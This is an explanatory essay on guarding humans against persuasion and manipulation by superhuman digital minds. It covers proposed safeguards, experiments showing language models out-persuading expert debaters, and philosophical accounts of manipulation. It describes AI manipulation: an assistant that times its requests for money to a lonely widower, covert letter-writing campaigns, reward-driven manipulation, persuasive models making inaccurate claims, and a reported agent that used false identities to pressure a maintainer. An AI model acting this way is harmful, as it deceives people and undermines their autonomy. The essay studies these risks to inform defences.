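# Protecting Humans from Manipulation and Interference by Superhuman Minds

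## What is being proposed, and against which dangers?

Some philosophers and AI researchers expect biological humans to share the world one day with digital minds, which run on computers and may be artificial intelligences or emulations of human brains. A few of these could become superhuman minds, far more capable than any person at reasoning, prediction and persuasion. A small literature examines how people could keep their own beliefs, values and customs alongside such minds. Proposals include limits on persuasion, protection for mental privacy (a person's claim that others should not learn or infer the contents of their mind without permission), intermediaries that check what superhuman minds send to people, and stricter rules of consent.

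The proposals make sense only if the superhuman minds have not seized power, some framework of law or agreement binds them, and humans still have institutions through which to make rules. A mind that had overthrown those institutions could ignore any limit on persuasion and would have little need to persuade anyone. Even if these conditions hold, there is still room for trouble, because a law-abiding mind can talk people into things, and so can a mind whose owner wants to sell them something.

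### Humans as a small and slow minority

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use ordinary facts about software to describe what such a society might look like. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries, and come to vastly outnumber humans. Upkeep would probably cost less than housing and feeding a human. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, from which Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. The inference is loose, since clock rate doesn't determine how many steps a thought takes. But even if a digital mind thought only a thousand times faster, a human's ten-second pause in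 conversation would give it the equivalent of nearly three hours to consider its next remark, and an hour's conversation would give it about six weeks to think.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median estimates suggested that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously. They also count only computer systems with subjective experience, a narrower class than the one that matters here, because a system that feels nothing can still persuade someone to give up their religion. Since 89% of respondents thought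 digital minds in this narrow sense were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, very persuasive systems may well come first. The median respondent expected only a tenth of digital minds to have social contact with humans as their purpose, though about a third of respondents expected most to have that purpose.

### Four dangers

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. In open persuasion the speaker hides nothing. Suppose a superhuman mind identifies itself to a farmer, tells her that it wants her to sell her land, gives its reasons, and answers every objection that she and her family can think of. Everything it says is true, and she sells. But a mind that capable might have persuaded her just as easily to keep the land, in which case her agreement is poor evidence that the sale was wise.

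Manipulation works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. One fairly clear case is a digital assistant that learns a widower is loneliest late on Sunday evenings and waits until then to ask him for money.

Covert influence is influence whose existence, source or aim the people affected cannot see. For example, during a town's debate over a new dam, one digital mind might write two hundred letters to the newspaper opposing the dam, each appearing to come from a different, unconnected resident. Even if every argument in the letters is sound, the townspeople will misjudge how many of their neighbours hold that view.

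Cultural domination, in which a stronger society's practices and values displace another's, can happen without anyone intending it. For example, digital composers might write music for each other, never communicating with the people of an island who overhear it. If the islanders come to prefer this music, then after two generations hardly anyone there might be able to play the old tunes.

A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for another. A rule that every text must carry its author's name would reveal who wrote the letters about the dam. It would not help the farmer, who already had that information, or the widower, who knows that he is talking to a machine. A ban on manipulation would protect the widower but would not help the island. The island is the hardest case, because a rule broad enough to save the old tunes would have to restrict conduct that the islanders welcomed.

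### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, posed two problems that apply across these cases: how to stop well-meaning AI systems from accidentally corrupting human values, and how to defend people against systems that do it deliberately. He began from two known weaknesses of machine learning. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a system give a confidently wrong answer. Distributional shift is the trouble a system has when its inputs stop resembling the data it learned from. Dai saw no reason to think human values were exempt from either weakness. People formed their values within a narrow range of circumstances and may judge sensibly only within that range.

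The accidental problem concerns AI systems that sincerely try to do what their users want. Such systems could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a weaker form. Dai also noticed that a system trying to find out what a person would like most is searching for whatever scores highest with that person, and may find adversarial examples along with things of real value. When a user asks for moral guidance, the same system might in good faith produce an argument that is wrong and extremely convincing. Making AI systems loyal and helpful, which many people would regard as the solution, would therefore not solve this problem.

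Deliberate manipulation is a danger where many AI systems serve different owners. Each owner gains by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attackers would have the easier job. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new value or begun to behave more profitably, and learning systems do well with a measurable result. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a comparable measure for that. Cutting off contact with AIs would mean cutting off other humans too, since any of them might pass on what an AI had told them, and the isolation would stunt a person's moral growth. People with simple, settled values would also have an advantage, because they can order their AI to block every message that might change their minds, while people who are unsure and still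 hope to learn cannot.

Critics of the analogy reply that humans, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when something strange is going on. Explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very unlike those in which they evolved. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check one another, but argued that both can fail in the same direction, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where even human persuaders have got past the check. Another objection is that if people can never recognise that their values have gone wrong, the problem has no solution, and if they can, they are already immune. But people may recognise the error only after it has affected them for years, as when someone leaves a cult after a decade.

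All of this is reasoning by analogy, and Dai offered no experiment to show how large the vulnerable region of human judgement is. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Wei Dai, 2025) still lists both intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI. When a commenter asked whether others had made progress on these problems, Dai answered that not much came to mind outside the circle of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in the field.

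### The proposed safeguards

The fullest list of countermeasures comes from Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, an outline of short claims that its two authors put forward "very tentatively" and decline to endorse officially. They treat persuasion as one of several ways in which minds may become easier to change, next to neurotechnology that could adjust human motivation and direct reprogramming of digital minds. They expect real benefits from this. People could break addictions, keep promises more reliably or bear adversity better. The harm would come from users who fail to foresee what a change will do to them, from pressure by employers, religious authorities, political movements or relatives, and from coercion by governments and criminals. Against such misuse they suggest:

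- stronger standards for informed consent;
- restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification;
- limits on human exposure to extreme AI persuasion, so that people would meet such systems, and surroundings that such systems have significantly altered, only through special interfaces or guardian AIs (protective systems on the human's side);
- early restrictions on deploying extreme persuasive abilities at all, until finer-grained defences are ready;
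- better cybersecurity, in line with the higher stakes of a break-in;
- procedures by which an earlier saved state of a digital mind observes the effects of a later modification and approves or vetoes it;
- norms, laws and technical standards that discourage exploitative, manipulative or polarising dealings between AIs and humans.

Elsewhere in the outline they also propose laws against deception by AIs, and they say that a sufficiently capable mind might violate someone's privacy just by thinking about that person.

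These measures differ widely in whom they protect. The saved-state procedure can help an emulated brain, but a biological human has no earlier copy to consult. Consent standards apply where someone asks a person to accept a change, such as an implant. They do not cover letters to a town's newspaper, because nobody asks the town's permission before sending them. Only the limits on exposure and deployment would do much for the farmer, whose persuader was honest throughout. The islanders get the least protection. The reference to altered surroundings or the general item on norms might cover them, but each is only a line long. Bostrom and Shulman also do not say how much persuasive ability counts as extreme or who would measure it. A rule that holds a system back until defences exist depends on somebody measuring that ability before release.

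Bostrom and Shulman worry most about changes that make people unwilling to undo them. A man might, without thinking through the drawbacks, accept a treatment that makes him perfectly loyal to a political movement, and afterwards regard any offer to reverse it as an invitation to treason. A cult member, by contrast, can still come to want to leave. If enough people became like the loyal man, the result would be lock-in, a state in which beliefs, values or institutions can no longer be revised from within. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many specific permanent choices early, above all any that "could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them", and would rather secure enough opportunity for careful reflection first.

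### The comparison with campaign finance

Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of speech, like freedom of thought and of reproduction, needs adapting for minds with superhuman abilities in that area. This is their answer to the concern that limiting what a mind may say to people looks like censorship. They compare such limits to campaign-finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. These laws let a billionaire hold and voice any opinion but limit the money spent on promoting it, on the ground that one speaker with enough resources can drown out the rest. A superhuman mind's resources would be its skill, its speed and the number of its copies.

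Ordinary free-speech rules rely on a rough balance between speakers. When one misleads the public, another can usually answer, and listeners can weigh the two. If one side has six weeks of preparation for every hour of debate, and can run as many voices as it likes, the other may never catch up. The legal scholar Helen Norton addressed a much cruder version of this problem after automated accounts spread propaganda during the 2016 American election. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), she argues that most theories of free speech protect speech largely because it gives listeners knowledge, informed choice and the means to govern themselves. On that view, a machine's speech can deserve constitutional protection even though no human is speaking. For the same reason, a government may regulate that speech when the speaker uses advantages of information and power to deceive or coerce.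 American law already allows governments to prohibit misleading advertising outright and to forbid professionals from giving inaccurate advice to their clients and patients. In *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners* (2019), Norton describes these as settings where the law puts listeners' interests first when they conflict with those of speakers.

Campaign finance is a weaker precedent than it first appears, at least in the United States. As Norton points out, the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld laws that make campaign speakers and contributors disclose who they are, but it is otherwise very reluctant to permit regulation in this field. Norton likewise proposes a disclosure rule, which would require a truthful label on speech produced by robots. Such a label would expose the letters about the dam but would not help the farmer. The rules for doctors and lawyers seem a closer model, because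 they limit what one party may say on the grounds that it knows more than the other. Norton also warns about this route, because companies now use the commercial speech doctrine, which courts developed to benefit consumers, to attack rules that protect consumers.

### Whether the language of rights fits

Some readers doubt that terms such as consent and freedom of speech apply here. In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a LessWrong post, Davis (2022) finds Bostrom and Shulman's outline too conservative and too anthropomorphic. He likens it to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic categories will no longer apply. He argues that rights and consent took shape among humans and other animals, which evolved to have needs of their own and to dislike being coerced. The makers of an AI, by contrast, choose what it will want, and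 therefore what it would consent to.

Davis illustrates this with a Senate campaign that trains propaganda bots to argue with voters online. After the candidate loses, the bots keep posting, with increasingly strained arguments for funding time-travel research so that people can still support him in that election. Davis thinks the mistake was to create bots that wanted to do this, and that asking whether their freedom of speech outweighs everyone else's peace misses that mistake. If training has shaped a bot entirely around posting, silencing it might be like suffocating a human, and so could be worse than silencing a person.

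In the discussion of Davis's post, one of the outline's two authors replied that the outline was what remained of an abandoned book, written to hold across a wide range of scenarios. He guessed that reasoning by analogy works poorly in this area, but thought that deduction from first principles might be just as prone to error, so he preferred to use both. A stronger defence of the safeguards on persuasion is that they mainly protect humans, who will still have the evolved needs and weaknesses for which people devised the language of rights, whereas Davis's examples concern the rights of digital minds. The widower's complaint against his assistant, for example, is an ordinary human one. Davis's point does apply to human consent, though. If a superhuman mind can shape what a person wants, it may also have produced that person's agreement, just as the campaign produced the bot's enthusiasm.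 Bostrom and Shulman concede this for AIs, writing that informed consent cannot reliably protect them where someone has engineered that consent.

Davis also argues that humans may have evolved habits of fairness because they lived among rough equals. They have mostly not extended those habits to weaker species that had something they wanted, such as their forest or their meat. Among superhuman minds, humans would be the weaker species. No wording of a consent standard gives the stronger minds a reason to keep their agreements with people. The proposals take for granted that they would, because they assume a framework of law that still binds.

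## How far can a more capable mind shift what people believe?

The limits Bostrom and Shulman propose depend on measuring persuasion, which experimenters do in a fairly standard way. They ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, have a persuader talk to them, and then ask again. A control group talks about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average answers at the end. An effect of ten points means the average answer moved ten points along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

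The persuaders in these experiments are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. None of the models tested was a superhuman mind, but in typed conversation they already persuade better than the most skilled humans researchers have compared them with.

### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal and then chatted by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and fourteen minutes. The researchers told the AI models to base their arguments on information.

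The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. One group was made up of the best performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group came from a British fundraising firm, and its typical member had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

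| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Forty-three debaters returned for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they gained only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

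When the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and pace, its lead over them fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was wrong.

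This matters for anyone drafting a rule, because a regulator can measure words per message and seconds per reply much more easily than fairness. Capping them would have a drawback, though, since people who talked to the slowed AI felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, either an AI or canvassers from the fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had once collected over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence. A pound is a small stake that few people would agonise over.

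The researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026, ten months after the typical policy conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

### What adds to a model's persuasiveness

An earlier and larger set of experiments varied the persuader instead of the opposition. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Each tenfold increase in a model's size, measured by the computation used in its initial training, added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Among commercial models, which different companies had refined in different ways,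 the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

Training after that first stage mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also used a second model, trained on past conversations to predict changes of opinion. It scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but well under one point for commercial ones. It made one small open-source model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a rule that covered only the largest developers would miss some very persuasive models.

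Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence also helped. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction.

Personalisation added surprisingly little in the British experiments, about 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect more in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They point out that the work of profiling people and writing for each of them has always held targeted persuasion back, and that language models may remove this obstacle. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that targeted messages were not clearly better than a generic one. The models in both the British experiments and this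 study had rather little information about their listeners. Even the fullest profiles in the British experiments held only a person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party, so the results leave open what a system could do if it could predict individuals in detail.

Argyle and her co-authors found that interaction did not clearly increase persuasion, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found a chat with an AI 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Hackenburg's team used much larger samples.

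Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a better-informed mind could be just as persuasive while saying only true things, and a law against false statements would hardly reduce its influence. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument can mislead by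 omission even if each claim in it is accurate.

### Elections, adverts and petitions

Views about a well-known politician are harder to move than views about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it moved them a couple of points, "not a huge effect", although the effects were larger than video adverts usually produce. About a third of the shift remained after a month, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots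 can persuade voters*. On a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots directly with adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They surveyed 19,145 people about two American policies and recorded whether each person supported or opposed them. Conversations with four AI models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and a seven-turn conversation takes longer. In a second survey, four models argued against whatever view the participant already held. Their average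 effects ranged from 12 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 19 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In their first survey, Chen and colleagues used the British team's exact instruction to argue from information but could not reproduce its overall advantage. In their second, the information instruction made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. The number of claims may therefore explain much of the British results without predicting persuasion in general, and a cap on message length might protect people less than those results suggest.

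Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Models that changed more opinions did not collect more signatures. Arguing from information is among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight tested for collecting signatures, though it still worked. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a regulator who measured only changes in belief would miss this influence.

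### People moved per million

Chen, Kalla and Le counted supporters and opponents, so their results can be converted into numbers of people. In their first survey, conversations with AI raised the share of people opposing a $15 federal minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. If a million similar people had such conversations, about 136,000 more of them would oppose that minimum wage immediately afterwards than if none had.

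That figure assumes that each of the million people reads about 600 words from the chatbot and types about 70 in reply. If each conversation lasted fourteen minutes, the typical length in the British policy experiments, together they would take about 233,000 hours. If the effect then faded to 14% of its original size, as it did in the British follow-up, about 19,000 people would still hold the new view ten months later.

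A campaign that can only invite people to chat would do far worse. Suppose that one in a hundred accepts, a figure chosen for illustration. The million invitations would then move about 1,400 people at first and fewer than 200 in the long run. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the costs using an older model. Including the expense of reaching people, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, mainly because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

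### The case for a low ceiling

One side of the dispute thinks these results suggest a limit that greater intelligence would not remove. People ignore most attempts to persuade them, and even a brilliant argument can't persuade someone who doesn't read it. All the large experiments paid their participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those who do.

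People also distrust persuaders. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against common misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gives some protection. Researchers have not found that merely labelling a message as AI-generated reduces its effect, which weakens the case for the truthful labels that Norton proposed. Targets sometimes refuse, too. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to press a real software maintainer, without success.

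People also forget. The follow-up surveys found that nearly seven-eighths of the effect disappeared within a year, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for a limit on how far a more capable mind can shift what people believe.

If the AI in the British experiments persuaded people through the volume of its claims, a faster mind would gain little, because its listener still has to read them. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If that trend held, another four points would take more than a hundred claims in fourteen minutes, or about eight a minute, and few people could take in that many. The gains from larger models are also gradual. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, a model trained with a million times more would gain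 fewer than ten points. A projection that far beyond the data is mostly guesswork, but it suggests that the curve would have to become much steeper before anyone could talk a whole population into anything.

### The case against a ceiling

The opposing view begins with Dai's suggestion that human judgement, like an image classifier, may have adversarial examples. Testing a classifier on ordinary pictures, however many, would never reveal them, and the persuasion experiments similarly test people on ordinary arguments. The closest any of them came to deliberately searching for human weak spots was choosing among a dozen or so replies that a language model had written in its usual way, which produced modest improvements. A search over millions of unusual messages, guided by a good model of one particular listener, might do no better, or it might find something no experimenter has seen.

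The slowed AI is also weaker evidence about superhuman minds than it first appears. It matched the coached debaters when both wrote short messages, so today's models seem no better than a champion at choosing what to say in fifty words. But the researchers only delayed its replies, without giving it anything useful to do in the meantime. A mind a thousand times faster than a human could do a day's planning during each delay, and no experiment has tested anything like this.

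Averages can also hide rare failures. If an argument could move one person in a thousand from 0 to 100, the average in a large experiment would shift by a tenth of a point and nobody would notice. This would hardly matter in an election, but it would matter a great deal if that one person guarded a dangerous laboratory.

Forgetting also does not protect people who keep talking to the same system. Suppose that every conversation adds ten points and that 40% of any change survives a month, roughly the share that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each one would approach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of forgetting, it would pass 50. This calculation assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, but people may grow bored or wary, or may have moved as far as they are willing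 to go. Nobody knows whether the effect weakens in this way, because almost all the evidence concerns single conversations.

The exceptions are small or indirect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a study in which people repeatedly discussed true and false information with a chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot corrected their mistakes each time, much as other chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. But when they judged new items without its help, their accuracy fell by nearly eight percentage points from each session to the next. The researchers suspect that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness caused the decline. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgements that persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people, with an average age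 under 23, completed the follow-up, so the study is weak support for a claim about human values.

Long contact would also let a persuader build a relationship with the listener. The persuaders in the British experiments were strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A digital mind that had helped someone through an illness, done their taxes and taught their children could easily get fourteen minutes of their attention, and that person would have good reasons to trust it. Inattention and distrust, the two strongest barriers in today's evidence, would then be much lower, whatever the mind's skill at argument.

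## What separates manipulation from honest influence?

In a persuasion experiment, a ten-point shift in someone's answer looks the same whether a sound argument or a trick caused it. A rule against manipulation has to distinguish the two, but philosophers have not agreed on how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews more than a dozen definitions and finds a counterexample or an open problem for nearly all of them.

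For a good test case, suppose a superhuman mind openly and truthfully persuades a farmer to sell her land, and can foresee her every reaction. It knows which sentence will make her hesitate, which will remind her of her father, and in what order she will raise her objections.

### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. Subliminal adverts would be a clear case if they worked as well as people imagine and made viewers buy a drink without thinking about it. Read strictly, this definition leaves out most of what people call manipulation. For example, a mother who makes her son feel guilty about spending Christmas elsewhere gets him to deliberate. A looser version counts any influence that works through something other than reasons. That would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and even a candidate's smart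 suit at a job interview, since the suit is little evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

The farmer's persuader does nothing wrong on either version of this account, because it works entirely through her reasoning. But it has power over her because it can predict that reasoning, so a rule based on this account would not protect her.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". The two hundred letters about the dam are a clear case. The usual counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent knows exactly what is going on. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend, but the teenager doesn't hide that either. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman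 (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, make a similar point about guilt trips and conclude that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. AI researchers still rely on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user.

The farmer's persuader does not count as manipulative under that last definition, because it has announced its objective. Whether it does under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition depends on what the farmer has to be aware of. She knows that it wants her to sell, and she hears its arguments, but she does not know, and could not easily find out, that it compared forty thousand ways of putting them and chose the one most likely to make her think of her father at the right moment.

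### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of them. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. Iago is again the clear example, because he makes Othello believe falsehoods and feel unwarranted suspicion.

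On this account, a speaker can manipulate someone without lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, all of them real. If the farmer's persuader dwelt on true stories of bankrupt farms until the farmer was more frightened than her finances justified, Noggle could call that manipulation.

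The difficulty is deciding whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards it as the most significant account of this kind. But if we judge by the influencer's ideals, a digital mind that sincerely believed attachment to land was a mistake could talk every farmer in the district out of it without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, though applying one requires somebody to know which attachments really are mistakes.

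Nagging is a counterexample here too, since a nagged parent may have no faulty beliefs or feelings. In the 2025 version of his account, Noggle replies that the parent makes a different mistake by acting against their own better judgement. That fits some parents, but others might reasonably decide that buying a phone is worth it to end the nagging.

### Indifference to good reasons

Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk thinks carelessness is enough. On his view, a manipulator picks a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals to the other person any reason to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. Software that tries out thousands of screen layouts and keeps whichever sells most is a clear case. Nobody planned to trick users, but the software is manipulative whether or not it can have intentions, because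 it picks layouts without regard to whether they show users a reason to buy.

The interview suit is again a problem for the definition, since the candidate wears it because suits work. The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. Selling might help the farmer's finances but break a promise she made to her father, and the definition does not settle which of these the persuader's method has to track.

Even so, this account best explains what might be wrong in her case. The answer depends on what the mind would have told her if the facts had been different. If it would have argued for the sale just as skilfully even if selling would ruin her, its method does not track her reasons, even though every sentence is true. Its method would track them if it would have advised her to keep the land in that case. Both kinds of mind might say the same words to her, so she could not tell from the conversation which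 one she was dealing with.

### Four marks for machines

These definitions were mostly written with human manipulators in mind, whereas AI systems may learn to manipulate without anyone having intended it. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the definitions with such systems in view and found that they draw on four marks:

- Incentive: changing people raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and check whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's beliefs or wants.
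- Intent: one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. A possible check is to alter what the system's actions do and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence.
- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted.

None of these is easy to apply. A system may have an incentive it never acts on, or do something manipulative by chance. Asking people whether a system has influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out get many more donors because people rarely change a default, but it's hard to say that this harms anyone. Judging harm also means deciding which changes in a person are bad and estimating how that person would have changed anyway.

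The widower's assistant has all four marks if its reward depends on his donations. The farmer's persuader has the incentive and the intent just as clearly, but so would a good mathematics tutor, whose job is to change what pupils believe. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one way to impute intention to an AI is to look at its foreseeable effects. By that test, a mind that foresees everything would intend everything it causes, so only covertness and harm could separate the tutor from the manipulator. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But the nagged parent knows about the influence and doesn't fit either description very well.

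A stricter rule that treated all intentional influence as manipulation would forbid tutoring. A cap on the total amount of influence might be more workable. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes simulations of humans interacting with truthful, non-coercive AI systems. When the AIs could affect the humans' values, those values changed drastically, even if the AIs' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The paper suggests building in fixed limits on how much an AI may affect values. Simple simulated agents are poor evidence about people, but the result illustrates how values could change a great deal without any dishonesty.

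### Can an honest argument be disrespectful?

The farmer might still have a complaint against a persuader who passes every test, including Gorin's and Klenk's. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker acts out of distrust in her judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. For example, a digital mind might send the farmer an unsolicited letter with a complete and accurate case against marrying her fiancé. She could resent the letter even though the digital mind may well judge such things better than she does.

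*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a comment on Tsai's paper, accepts that such persuasion can be objectionable but gives a different reason: it goes against the person's will. This objection would be easier to turn into a rule, since an official can find out whether the person told the mind to stop.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that withholding an argument can itself be paternalistic. He imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence with him but says nothing because he thinks she can't weigh it. Galley argues that this silence treats Rebecca as something to manage instead of someone to reason with. By arguing with her, David would at least have trusted her to judge his reasons. Galley also thinks that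 Tsai's examples get their force from something other than the giving of reasons. If he is right, shielding people from superhuman arguments on the grounds that they can't cope would insult them more than the arguments would. But a community that chose such a shield for itself would differ from Rebecca, because nobody else would have made the decision for it.

Galley concedes that a persuader goes wrong by leaving no room to argue back. The farmer has room in the sense that she can object for as long as she likes, but the mind prepared its answer to each objection before she thought of it, and she has almost no chance of changing its view.

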